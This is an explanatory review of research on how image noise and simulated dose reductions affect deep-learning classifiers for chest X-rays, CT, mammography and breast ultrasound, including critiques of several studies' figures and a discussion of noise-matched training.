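For each pair of diseases, Jiu and colleagues trained a network to decide which of the two an image showed, not whether the patient was ill. Some pairs were hard to tell apart even without noise. On clean images, AUC was 0.881 for oedema against pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung), but only 0.550 for fibrosis (scarring) against pleural thickening, which is barely better than chance.

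The large falls all come from severity 10, which for quantum noise means 10 photons per pixel at full brightness. Jiu and colleagues describe that level as a stress test, not a model of routine exposure. They plot the results for weaker noise but give numbers only for severity 10, so the study provides little evidence about the modest dose cuts a hospital might make.

Which kind of noise did more harm depended on the task. For distinguishing pneumothorax from atelectasis, AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.382 under quantum noise but only to 0.614 under electronic noise. For distinguishing effusion (fluid around the lung) from oedema, electronic noise lowered AUC from 0.740 to 0.278, while quantum noise did less harm. Jiu and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely on sharp edges for one task and broad texture for the other, but they did not test this. The comparison is also uneven because electronic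 noise is much stronger than quantum noise at severity 10.

For the three pairs of diseases that look most different on a radiograph, AUC fell by an average of 0.212 under quantum noise and 0.230 under electronic noise. The clean AUCs for these pairs were 0.605, 0.706 and 0.881, an average of 0.731, so noise reduced the average to 0.519 and 0.501 respectively. Chance is 0.5, so the networks had lost almost all their ability to tell these diseases apart. Jiu and colleagues say that the average stayed well above chance, but their figures don't support this.

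The study also concludes that classification withstands noise better than segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ pixel by pixel. For the lungs, it reports that the strongest electronic noise lowered an overlap score by 0.88, but its table gives a score of 0.76 without noise, and the score cannot go below zero. Segmentation may well be more fragile, but these figures are also too inconsistent to show by how much.

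Some of the test sets were probably very unbalanced. For fibrosis against infiltration (a hazy or patchy shadow), AUC was only 0.605, yet the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.963. A program that always names the more common disease has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is that disease's share of the cases, so a share of 93% is enough to reach 0.963. With so few cases of the rarer disease, AUC can vary widely by chance, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

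### Small average changes after simulated dose cuts

Erenstein and colleagues studied a more ordinary task, detecting whether a condition is present. For each of seven conditions, they assembled 4,670 to 10,000 radiographs, half with the condition and half without. They used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. They trained a separate network for each condition at each of two image sizes, 14 networks in all, and tested each one at two reduced doses, which gave 28 comparisons with the original images.

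The table gives the AUC on the original images and how much it changed after each dose cut.

| Condition | Larger images: original AUC | Change, 50% cut | Change, 75% cut | Smaller images: original AUC | Change, 50% cut | Change, 75% cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atelectasis | 0.824 | +0.003 | +0.003 | 0.848 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.813 | −0.006 | −0.006 | 0.861 | 0 | +0.002 |
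| Oedema | 0.939 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0.942 | +0.001 | 0 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.849 | −0.005 | −0.012 | 0.863 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Fracture | 0.733 | −0.002 | +0.003 | 0.736 | +0.001 | 0 |
| Lung lesion | 0.734 | +0.003 | +0.014 | 0.758 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Pneumonia | 0.777 | −0.003 | −0.017 | 0.804 | 0 | −0.005 |

The average absolute change in AUC was 0.006 for the larger images and 0.002 for the smaller ones. The paper's text gives 0.005 for the larger images, but its table implies 0.006. The text also gives the largest change as 0.014, for pneumonia, but the published AUCs fall by 0.017, from 0.777 to 0.760. The AUCs for the 50% and 75% cuts differ by 0.014, so the paper may have compared the wrong pair of numbers. Neither error changes the conclusion that the average effect was small.

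Six of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant. If noise had no effect, about 1.4 would reach significance by chance. Two of the six were improvements, of 0.003 for atelectasis and 0.014 for lung lesions. The test could detect a change as small as 0.003 because it compared the same patients at each dose. Erenstein and colleagues report the P values only as below 0.040, so it isn't clear which results would remain significant after correction for 28 tests.

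Image size affected AUC more than dose did. The networks with smaller images had a higher AUC in all seven conditions, averaging 0.830 against 0.810 for those with larger images. Larger images contain more detail, but the networks given them evidently gained nothing from it, perhaps because their training was short. Fine-grained noise has less effect on a network that makes little use of fine detail.

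### Patient positioning and a hidden drop

For a standing patient, the X-ray beam normally enters through the back, which gives a posterior-anterior (PA) view. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take an anterior-posterior (AP) view, with the beam entering through the front. Erenstein and colleagues found that AUC differed between the two views by 0.087 on average, about 14 times the average effect of dose in the larger images. The biggest gap was 0.189, for an enlarged heart.

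The gap reflects differences in the patients and images as well as the direction of the beam. Patients with AP views were older. When Erenstein and colleagues inspected 100 images of each kind, they found quality faults such as rotation or missing anatomy in 52 AP images and 15 PA images. Drips, monitoring leads and similar lines appeared in 73 AP images and 13 PA images.

Separating the views also shows a larger effect of noise on enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest that contains the heart and great vessels. In PA images at the larger size, AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.747 at half the dose and 0.717 at a quarter. It fell only from 0.772 to 0.768 in AP images and from 0.849 to 0.837 across all images.

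The overall AUC of 0.849 is higher than the AUC in either view because it also includes pairs of patients with different views, which the network must have ranked especially well. A likely reason is that the condition was more common in one view and the network gave that view higher scores. Mild noise doesn't hide which view an image shows, so the overall AUC can stay steady while the network gets worse at detecting the condition within a view.

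The fall of 0.062 is the largest of 56 comparisons by view, so chance has probably exaggerated it. But the fall grew with larger dose cuts, and the network for smaller images also had a significant fall in PA images, from 0.840 to 0.828. "Minimal clinical impact" is a reasonable description of the averages but is less well supported for this group.

### Head CT at a sixteenth of the tube current

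Earlier work on CT also found that a classifier could tolerate a large dose cut. In *Assessing Robustness to Noise*, Hooper, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program trained at a well-funded hospital would work on low-cost scanners. They trained a network to sort head scans into normal and abnormal, using 9,776 scans, 984 of them for testing. The abnormal scans showed a range of problems, including bleeding, stroke and fractures.

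Hooper and colleagues simulated a lower tube current, which produces fewer photons, by converting the scans back into projections, adding noise to the projections and reconstructing the images. The average AUC of three training runs was 0.771 on the original scans. At one-sixteenth of the current, it fell by 0.65%, or about 0.005, which is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.006).

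Some of the network's calls changed even though the AUC was stable. Hooper and colleagues compared the calls on original and noisy scans and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the network flagged about half the scans, this means that roughly 5% of its calls changed.

The original scans used 123 to 440 milliamperes, so a sixteenth of that is about 8 to 28 milliamperes. The simulation left out electronic noise, which could matter at such low currents. The result is therefore good evidence about quantum noise but weaker evidence about a real scanner at those currents.

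The same network failed when Hooper and colleagues simulated scans that covered only a quarter of the usual angles. Missing angles distort the anatomy in a fixed way, so the result is an artefact rather than noise. The network called almost every scan abnormal, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98 but a specificity of 0.04. With 55% of scans abnormal, its accuracy would be about 56%, almost the same as calling every scan abnormal. A network can therefore tolerate a large increase in noise and still fail when something else about the scan changes.

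### Checking simulated noise against repeated scans

Researchers can scan a phantom hundreds of times to see how often a classifier changes its answer. In *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness of a Deep Neural Network-based Multi-class*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to label CT slices as brain and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, or leg and foot. The training data came from 37 patients and ten scans of a whole-body phantom.

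They scanned one slice of the phantom in each body region 150 times at each of two doses. The higher dose, 200 milliampere-seconds (mAs), was usual for high-quality scans at their hospital. The lower dose, 25 mAs, was the lowest their scanner allowed. Cutting the dose to an eighth should make quantum noise about 2.8 times as strong.

For the simulation, Peng and colleagues scanned each slice another 20 times and averaged the images to remove most of the noise. They then subtracted the average from each scan, which left 20 images of noise. Because CT noise varies across the image, they measured the noise power spectrum separately in small patches. They generated 1,000 artificial noise patterns for each dose.

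At 25 mAs, real noise changed the network's classification in 57.3% of the chest scans, 28.7% of the leg and foot scans, 18% of the brain and neck scans, and none of the abdomen and pelvis scans. Simulated noise changed it in 59.6% of the chest scans, and no difference between simulated and real results was statistically significant. With 150 real scans, however, a difference of about 11 percentage points for the chest can't be ruled out.

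These flip rates describe four individual slices, not groups of patients. The network mistook one chest slice for the abdomen in 86 of its 150 scans, but another slice could have been much more or less stable.

Peng and colleagues then repeated the training 100 times with the same data and settings, though random steps in the training made each network slightly different. All the networks did well on clean images, but 14 gave unstable answers at 25 mAs. The average flip rate for the chest was 1.23%, compared with 57.3% for the first network. Peng and colleagues had chosen the first network because it scored highest on clean test images among ten candidates, so a high score on clean images did not guarantee stability.

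The task limits what can be concluded about diagnosis. Peng and colleagues expect the network to use the size and shape of the whole body section, and they warn that the result may not apply to lung nodules, which are small.

### Lung nodules and image reconstruction

In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial nodule detector on real scans of a chest phantom. They placed artificial nodules of four sizes in the phantom and scanned it three times at each of six doses. Some nodules were solid and others imitated ground-glass nodules, which are fainter.

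The table shows the share of nodules the program found with filtered back projection, a traditional way to calculate the image that removes little noise. Each percentage comes from 12 readings. Contrast is the difference in brightness between nodule and lung, measured in Hounsfield units, the CT scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. It is 1,000 for the solid nodules and 270 for the ground-glass ones. For an ideal observer looking at one slice, the detectability index is proportional to contrast times diameter, divided by the noise.

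| Nodule | Contrast × diameter (mm) | Found at 5.1 mGy | Found at 0.3 mGy | Found at 0.1 mGy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solid, 12 mm | 12,000 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Solid, 8 mm | 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Solid, 5 mm | 5,000 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Ground-glass, 12 mm | 3,240 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Solid, 3 mm | 3,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ground-glass, 8 mm | 2,160 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Ground-glass, 5 mm | 1,350 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
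| Ground-glass, 3 mm | 810 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tsuchiya and colleagues cut the tube current to a sixteenth, lowering the radiation dose from 5.1 to 0.3 milligray (mGy). The same reduction had almost no effect in the head CT study. Here, the program still found nearly all the large, high-contrast nodules but missed many of the small or faint ones. A nodule's contrast multiplied by its diameter predicts this pattern fairly well, although the program found 3 mm solid nodules less often than this product predicts, perhaps because the scanner blurs such small objects.

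The collapse at 0.1 mGy has a different cause. A 12 mm solid nodule should not become undetectable at the same dose as a faint 8 mm one. The program searches for nodules only inside the area it identifies as lung, and Tsuchiya and colleagues show an example in which noise made it misidentify that area. False positives also fell to zero at this dose, which is consistent with the program no longer searching the lungs. Two radiologists who knew where the nodules were could still see 62.5% of them.

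Changing the reconstruction method prevented the collapse. With deep learning reconstruction, which uses a neural network to reduce noise, the program found 65.6% of all nodules at the lowest dose. With two other noise-reducing methods, it found 62.5% and 63.5%. It found no 5 mm ground-glass nodules at that dose with any method. The review *Early Detection of Lung Cancer* reports that 10- to 20-fold dose cuts did not affect AI accuracy for ground-glass nodules. The phantom results suggest that such a claim needs to specify the nodule size and the reconstruction method.

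A small test on patients' scans also found little effect from noise, but it supports only weak conclusions. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, added Gaussian noise to 21 finished chest scans containing 126 nodules. A public detection network found 57 nodules on the original scans, 53 at a simulated half dose and 52 at a quarter dose. The fall from 57 to 52 has a P value of 0.06 even if the network lost five nodules and gained none. Sensitivity on the original scans was only 45.2%, which is surprisingly low because the network was trained on LUNA16, a collection of scans from the same database as the test scans.

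Soliman found that slice thickness had a larger effect. Averaging neighbouring slices to imitate 5 mm slices reduced the number of detected nodules to 33. Averaging lowers the noise, but it also reduces a small nodule's contrast by blending it with the lung above and below, and for this network the loss of contrast mattered more.

### Mammography

Mammograms are useful for testing whether lesion size matters, because a mass may be a centimetre wide, while microcalcifications, which are specks of calcium, can be well under a millimetre. AuntMinnie's *Rolling back FFDM dose influences diagnostic accuracy experiment shows* reports a simulation with human readers in which halving the dose had little effect on the detection of malignant masses but notably affected the detection of microcalcifications.

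*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, is consistent with the finding for masses. The researchers created 1,200 digital breasts, inserted masses with a radius of 5 to 9 mm into half of them, and simulated X-ray images at 20% to 100% of the recommended dose. They included no microcalcifications. They describe minimal effects of dose on AUC in the results section, but write in the abstract that performance drops at lower exposure.

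The study's design made a drop in performance hard to detect. The networks received images of 224 × 224 pixels, and shrinking the originals to that size would have averaged away much of the noise. Sizikova and colleagues also had only 50 test images for each combination of settings. With 25 images in each class, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) describes research by Sarah Verboom and colleagues, who simulated five faults in 80 mammograms, including quantum noise, correlated noise and reduced sharpness. At a quality that radiologists would not accept, AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.61 for one commercial program and from 0.95 to 0.87 for another. Their recall decisions changed in 32% and 22% of cases. These figures pool all five faults, so noise may have caused only part of the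 decline.

Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, isolated the effect of exposure more directly. They X-rayed a breast phantom containing one 16 mm mass, repeated each setting five times and recorded a commercial program's lesion risk score, on a scale of 1 to 100. With the tungsten and rhodium combination used as the clinical baseline, scores were low only at the weakest exposures. At the normal voltage, that meant 10 mAs, 86% below the usual 71. Increasing exposure beyond that made little consistent difference.

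Scores varied widely across repeated images of the same phantom at the same exposure setting. They ranged from 33 to 56 at the normal clinical setting and from 36 to 63 at about half that exposure. The average was higher at the lower exposure, 51 against 42, but with only five images at each setting, the difference could easily be chance. Alström and colleagues point out that the spread covered several risk categories, so a single image gives only a rough idea of how the program would score the same lesion again.

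Higher exposure didn't show a simple benefit in real screening data either. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) analysed 28,278 mammograms and found that the specificity of a combined AI model fell by 4.5% when exposure increased by one standard deviation. More exposure should reduce noise, but machines also use more of it for thick or dense breasts, which are harder to read. The analysis adjusted for several clinical factors, but it can't isolate the effect of noise as well as repeated images of one phantom can.

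### Why the results disagree

The same fall in AUC means different things at different baselines. A classifier with an AUC of 0.55 has only 0.05 to lose before it reaches chance, while one at 0.90 has 0.40. A fairer comparison is the share of the advantage over chance that noise removes:

share lost = (clean AUC − noisy AUC) / (clean AUC − 0.5).

| Test | Clean AUC | Noisy AUC | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
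| Head CT, one-sixteenth of the tube current | 0.771 | 0.766 | 2% |
| Pneumonia, 75% dose cut, larger images | 0.777 | 0.760 | 6% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum, PA view, 75% dose cut, larger images | 0.779 | 0.717 | 22% |
| Disease pairs that look different, quantum severity 10 | 0.731 | 0.519 | 92% |
| Disease pairs that look different, electronic severity 10 | 0.731 | 0.501 | Nearly 100% |

The two chest studies have overlapping clean AUCs, and the gap between their results remains large on this scale, so the baseline doesn't explain their disagreement.

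The amount of noise explains much more. In the dose study, the 75% cut left an error of only about 0.19 grey steps out of 255 in the larger images given to the networks. Quantum noise at severity 10 has a standard deviation of 57 steps in a mid-grey area, about 300 times as much. Even if software had shrunk the images eightfold after adding this noise, about 7 steps would remain, nearly 40 times the error in the dose study. The wrist-fracture classifier that Lin and colleagues tested lost 14.7 percentage points of accuracy at 6 steps, so noise much weaker than severity 10 can reduce a classifier's accuracy.

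Shrinking the images is the main reason so little noise reached the networks in the dose study, as Erenstein and colleagues suggest. But low resolution doesn't explain every stable result. Hooper and colleagues gave their network head CT slices at the full 512 × 512 pixels, and its performance still remained stable when tube current was cut 16-fold.

The size and contrast of the diagnostic feature help to explain that result. Many abnormalities in the head cover a large area, so the noise across them partly cancels. A feature 8 mm wide covers 400 times the area of one 0.4 mm wide, so at equal contrast its detectability index is 20 times as high in the same white noise. Real microcalcifications have higher contrast than masses, which narrows the difference. The lung-nodule phantom provides the clearest evidence for this explanation, because the program, scanner and noise were the same for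 every nodule.

It may also explain why quantum noise did so much harm in the task involving pneumothorax, where the visible edge of the lung is often a thin line. But the noise may also have hidden chest drains, which Jiu and colleagues' networks may have partly relied on to identify pneumothorax. Earlier studies had found that networks learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. Erenstein and colleagues therefore excluded pneumothorax, because 30 of 100 randomly chosen images with the condition showed a drain, but Jiu and colleagues kept it.

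A classifier can be sensitive to noise even when the feature that distinguishes the classes is large, because the network may not use that feature. Although a whole chest is far larger than any lesion, the first network that Peng and colleagues tested often misclassified noisy chest slices as abdomen. Most of their other networks were trained on the same images and did not have this weakness.

Chance in training can therefore make two studies disagree even when they use the same data and noise. If 14% of training runs produce a network with the problem, a study that trains one network has an 86% chance of missing it, and a study that trains three has a 64% chance. Erenstein and colleagues tested one trained network for each condition and image size. Jiu and colleagues averaged results across three network designs, which makes the result less dependent on any one network but can hide a severe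 failure in one of them.

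## Lost information and mismatch with the training images

Most of the networks that Peng and colleagues trained classified the noisy chest scans correctly, so the scans still contained the information needed for the right answer. The network that misclassified the chest as the abdomen could not use that information.

Noise can lower a classifier's performance by destroying information, which no reader can recover, or by making images unlike those the network learned from. Retraining the network may fix the mismatch with its training images, but lost information requires a better image.

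### The limit set by an ideal observer

An ideal observer is a hypothetical reader that makes the best possible use of an image. It knows how often every possible image occurs in patients with and without the disease, and it scores an image y by the likelihood ratio

Λ(y) = p(y | diseased) / p(y | healthy).

A ratio of 9 means that the image is nine times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. Scoring images by this ratio gives the highest possible AUC.

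Adding noise cannot raise this best achievable AUC. If it could, a reader with the clean images could add the noise, apply the best method for noisy images, and outperform the ideal observer on clean images, which is impossible by definition. The same argument applies to any processing that doesn't depend on the diagnosis, including denoising, sharpening and shrinking. Information theorists call this general rule the data processing inequality.

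Even a perfect image can't always distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones, because some have similar anatomy. *Ideal observer estimation for binary tasks with stochastic object models* (Xu and Noo, 2026) calls this limit intrinsic class separability and shows how an imperfect image weakens the evidence further. A noisy image is consistent with many slightly different anatomies. The ideal observer averages the likelihood ratio over all of them, weighting each by its probability in a healthy patient with that image. Suppose anatomy A is nine times as common among diseased patients and anatomy B is nine times as common among healthy ones. A clear image of A has a likelihood ratio of 9. If noise makes A and B equally probable in a healthy patient with that image, the ratio falls to (9 + 1/9) / 2, or about 4.6.

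In CT, the limit depends on the scanner's raw measurements. Li, Villa and colleagues explain in *Application of learned ideal observers* (2024) that no reconstruction method can raise performance above that of an ideal observer working on those measurements. At the lowest dose, the nodule detector that Tsuchiya and colleagues tested found nodules only with noise-reducing reconstruction, so the raw measurements must already have contained information about those nodules.

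The limit applies to the best possible classifier. A real network performs below that limit, so noise can sometimes improve its results, for example by changing what it learns in training.

### How noise disturbs a network

Anatomy contains much less fine detail than coarse structure, whereas white noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, so noise overwhelms the fine detail first. Many filters in the first layers of a network respond to such detail. A simple edge filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, which gives 0 in a flat area. If each pixel has independent noise with an SD of 6 grey steps, the filter's output has an SD of 6√2, or about 8.5. A filter that averages 3 × 3 pixels would reduce the noise to an SD of 2.

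Most networks then replace negative outputs with zero. In the flat area, this raises the edge filter's average output from 0 to 3.4. Later layers combine outputs over large areas, which cancels random variation but not the increase in the average, so the network picks up weak signs of edges everywhere.

Many networks also rescale each filter's output using a mean and SD recorded during training, a step called batch normalisation. If noise raises the average output by 3.4 and the recorded SD is 2, later layers receive values that average 1.7 higher than in training. This can shift every patient's score, and a new threshold may correct the shift. The mean and SD can also be recalculated from noisy images, without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

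A network may also have learned to recognise a disease by its texture, which noise can hide or imitate. If noise differs between healthy and diseased patients in the training images, the network can even learn the noise as a sign of disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added noise to training images as a false clue to the class. In the test images, noise was equally common in both classes, so it no longer indicated the class. Even a network trained on clean images did significantly worse on these noisy test images, which shows that noise can worsen performance even when the network hasn't learned to use it as a clue.

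### Separating the two causes

In a clean-trained test, the network learns from the original images and then classifies noisier ones, so the decline in performance reflects both lost information and mismatch. In a matched-noise test, the training images have the same kind and level of noise as the test images, which removes most of the mismatch. The difference between the two results estimates how much of the decline was due to mismatch.

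Suppose a classifier combines two independent measurements, one of coarse shape and one of fine texture. Each is 1 unit higher on average in diseased patients. The SD within each group is 1 for shape and 0.5 for texture. The best weight for each measurement is the difference between the groups divided by the variance, which is 1 for shape and 4 for texture. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* applies the same rule to each spatial frequency, dividing the signal by the noise power. With weights w₁ and w₂ and variances v₁ and v₂,

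d′ = (w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂).

In the table, fine noise adds a random error with an SD of 2 to the texture measurement, and coarse noise adds the same error to the shape measurement.

| AUC | Clean images | Fine noise | Coarse noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier trained on clean images | 0.943 | 0.665 | 0.881 |
| Classifier trained with fine noise | 0.807 | 0.784 | 0.652 |
| Best possible | 0.943 | 0.784 | 0.926 |

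Fine noise lowers the AUC of the classifier trained on clean images by 0.278. The classifier still gives texture four times the weight of shape, although texture is now mostly noise. Training with fine noise cuts the texture weight from 4 to 0.24 and raises AUC by 0.119, to 0.784. This gain is the part of the fall caused by mismatch. The remaining 0.159 is due to lost information.

With real networks, the division is less exact. A matched network isn't an ideal observer, so some of the remaining decline may come from too little training data and not from lost information. Noise can also improve training. Adding new random noise each time an image is shown to the network can reduce overfitting, in which the network memorises individual training images. A matched network may then outperform the original one, even though its images contain less information. Results also vary by chance between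 training runs, so each design needs several runs.

Retraining a network on degraded images can show that its errors came from mismatch with the training images rather than from lost information. Hooper and colleagues' head CT network failed on scans with missing angles, but a network trained on such scans performed almost as well on them as the original did on complete scans.

### Lung nodules at five simulated doses

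*Automated pulmonary nodule classification from low-dose CT images using ERBNet* (Ahmadyar, Kamali-Asl and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test on small blocks cut from chest CT scans. The network had to separate 400 nodules from 400 other structures, such as blood vessels. The researchers trained one version on the original scans and a separate version for each simulated dose.

| Dose of test images | AUC, trained on original scans | AUC, trained at the same dose |
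|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 60% | 0.502 | 0.957 |
| 40% | 0.517 | 0.953 |
| 20% | 0.512 | 0.941 |
| 10% | 0.506 | 0.924 |

At a tenth of the dose, matched training recovered 0.418 of the 0.476 lost, so mismatch appears to account for nearly 90% of the decline. But the clean-trained network did no better at 60% of the dose than at 10%. Quantum noise is about 2.4 times as strong at 10%, so if noise were the cause, the results should have been worse there.

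The simulation probably made the low-dose images differ from the original scans in more than noise. Ahmadyar and colleagues calculated artificial projections from the finished scans, added Poisson noise and reconstructed the images. These steps could have changed the sharpness or brightness of every low-dose image, and the original scans did not go through them. Passing the original scans through the same steps without adding noise would have shown how much of the collapse in performance came from the processing. The network trained at 10% of the dose had an AUC of only 0.513 on the original scans, although those scans contained the most information.

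The reported AUCs near 0.5 are also hard to reconcile with the same network's sensitivity and specificity of about 60% at the lowest dose. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, those figures would correspond to an AUC of about 0.64. The matched results, which are easier to interpret, suggest that a network can still identify most nodules at a tenth of the simulated dose if it was trained on similar images.

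### Breast ultrasound and missed cancers

Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht, Uysal and colleagues (2026) also compared clean-trained and matched-noise tests in *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*. They used a public collection of 780 scans from 600 women, with each scan labelled normal, benign or malignant. They tested a small custom network and the larger Inception V3, which had already been trained on other images.

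They added Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise, each at low, moderate and high levels. Speckle is the grainy pattern that interfering echoes produce in ultrasound. Researchers usually simulate it by multiplying each pixel by a random factor.

On clean images, Inception V3 had an accuracy of about 91% and identified 83% of malignant cases, while the custom network had an accuracy of 72% and identified only 49%. When Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues tested these networks on noisy images, the custom network lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise, and Inception V3 lost about 32 points under the strongest Poisson noise. Speckle noise had less effect on accuracy, but at its highest level it still reduced the share of malignant cases identified.

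As noise increased, Inception V3 more often classified malignant lesions as benign. Under severe Gaussian or Poisson noise, the custom network sometimes identified more malignant cases than before, but only because it classified more lesions as malignant, including benign ones.

Under severe Gaussian noise, the custom network's accuracy fell to about 46%. Lost information can't explain accuracy this low, because a program that ignored the images and always answered "benign" would score 56%, the share of benign scans in the collection. Matched training raised the network's accuracy to 72%, the same as on clean images. This was the largest relative improvement in the study, at 56.5%.

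However, matched training reduced the share of malignant cases that both networks identified under severe Gaussian noise. Accuracy can rise while this share, called sensitivity, falls if the network produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose a test set has 200 malignant images and 600 others, and the clean-trained network flags 140 of the malignant images and 370 of the others. Its accuracy is 46% and its sensitivity is 70%. If the matched network flags 90 of the malignant images and 114 of the others, accuracy rises to 72% but sensitivity falls to 45%.

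In this example, matched training improved the separation between the groups, and a lower threshold could detect some of the missed cancers. A similar change may explain the custom network's result, but is less likely to explain Inception V3's, since that network was already missing more cancers as noise increased. For either network, a hospital that looked only at accuracy could choose the version that misses more cancers.

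The absolute figures are less reliable because of how Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues divided the data. For each scan, the collection includes a mask, a black-and-white image that marks the lesion's outline. The researchers used scans and masks as separate images and did not keep each pair together when they divided the data. A network could therefore be trained on a lesion's mask and tested on the scan of the same lesion, or the reverse. This data leakage can make performance look better than it would be on new patients.

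Noise also affects masks differently from scans. Masks are mostly black, and Poisson and multiplicative speckle noise leave pure black pixels unchanged, while Gaussian noise alters them. Part of the difference between noise types may therefore come from the masks, so the study is weak evidence about which type does the most harm to ultrasound scans.

In *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) avoided this overlap by training on 8,617 images from a hospital in Ningbo, China, and testing on the public collection. When trained on clean images, ResNet did worst of their three classifiers, with accuracy falling by about 40% and sensitivity by about 75%. After training with noise, it had the highest accuracy and was the least affected by noise. The change in ranking suggests that much of its original decline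 came from mismatch with the training images.

### The pneumonia study in which specificity rose

*The effect of gaussian noise on pneumonia detection on chest radiographs* (Kusk, 2022) reported no performance drop at any of five levels of Gaussian noise. The study used a public set of 5,856 radiographs, 4,273 of them with pneumonia. It trained and tested a separate network at each noise level, so the test images had the same level of noise as the training images. The result therefore doesn't show how an existing classifier would perform if a hospital lowered its radiation dose.

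Surprisingly, the networks did much better with noise. Specificity was 76.1% on the original images and between 94.4% and 98.7% on the noisy ones. The counts below assume the dataset's standard test set of 390 pneumonia and 234 normal images, which fits all the published percentages.

| | Original images | Five noise levels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia cases identified, of 390 | 385 (98.7%) | 378 to 383 (96.9% to 98.2%) |
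| Normal images cleared, of 234 | 178 (76.1%) | 221 to 231 (94.4% to 98.7%) |
| All correct, of 624 | 563 (90.2%) | 604 to 609 (96.8% to 97.6%) |

Noise added independently of the diagnosis can't supply the information needed to correctly identify at least 43 more patients as healthy. A badly placed threshold explains only part of the improvement. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a better threshold on the original images would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 93% each, still below the results with noise.

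The network trained on the original images did worse than all five networks trained with noise, so its result is the unusual one. It may have learned poorly by chance in its single training run. Noise may also have reduced overfitting, since there were only a few thousand training images.

The network could also have used the noise itself to identify pneumonia. If normal radiographs had more pixels than pneumonia radiographs, and the software added noise before shrinking them all to one size, shrinking would have removed more noise from the normal images. For example, averaging would divide the noise by 10 in an image shrunk from 2,000 pixels wide to 200, but only by 5 in one shrunk from 1,000. The pneumonia images would then be grainier, and the network could use that difference to classify them.

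Further tests could distinguish these explanations. Training the original network several times would show whether the first run was unusually poor. If the networks trained with noise also did better on clean images, reduced overfitting would be a plausible cause. Researchers could check for a false clue by testing whether graininess alone predicts the diagnosis. Without such tests, the study shows that a network can learn to detect pneumonia in images with added noise, but not that noise makes the task easier.

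### Training with noise

Peng and colleagues used adaptive retraining to correct their unstable network. They added simulated noise to scans, found the noisy scans that changed the network's output, added those to the training data and trained the network further. Two rounds were enough to reduce the instability at both doses. This method concentrates training on cases the network gets wrong, but it helps only if the simulated noise resembles the scanner's.

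Adding noise during training can also make a network less likely to classify images by hospital instead of by disease. In *Noise Injection* (2025), Mai and Hall trained a network on about 500 chest radiographs to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The images of the two diseases came from different collections, so the network could use differences in equipment or image processing to tell them apart. During training, they randomly applied Gaussian, Poisson, speckle or salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black or white pixels). The Gaussian noise had an SD of about 25 grey steps out of 255.

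Mai and Hall tested the network on held-out images from the same collections and on images from outside collections. They repeated the experiment with four combinations of training data, averaging 31 training runs for each. Each pair of figures in the table gives the AUC without and then with noise in training.

| Source of COVID-19 images / other pneumonia images | Same collections | Outside collections | Gap |
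|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spain (BIMCV) / Spain (PadChest) | 0.886, 0.858 | 0.827, 0.879 | 0.060, 0.021 |
| Germany / US (NIH) | 0.925, 0.905 | 0.747, 0.774 | 0.178, 0.131 |
| Germany / Spain (PadChest) | 0.999, 0.971 | 0.721, 0.768 | 0.278, 0.203 |
| Spain (BIMCV) / US (NIH) | 0.895, 0.790 | 0.661, 0.713 | 0.233, 0.077 |

Noise training raised AUC on outside images by 0.027 to 0.052. The reduction in the gap between AUC on images from the training collections and AUC on outside images overstates this benefit, because the gap also shrinks when AUC on images from the training collections falls. That fall accounted for two-thirds of the reduction in the last row. In the first row, the network did better on outside images than on images from the training collections after noise training.

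Noise may hide faint traces of a hospital's image processing, but large labels and differences in positioning remain visible. This could explain why substantial gaps persisted when the training images for the two diseases came from different countries. When trained on German and US images, the network recognised only 12% of COVID-19 cases from outside sources, whether or not noise was added during training.

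Training with one type of noise can make a classifier perform worse on clean images and on images with another type of noise. In the invented shape-and-texture example, training with fine noise lowers the AUC on clean images from 0.943 to 0.807, because the classifier no longer uses helpful texture. Under coarse noise, its AUC falls to 0.652, compared with 0.881 for the version trained on clean images.

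The benefit also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues found that noise training helped networks classify breast lesions and trace their outlines, but not locate them. Two of their three detection networks did worse after training with noise than after training on the original images.

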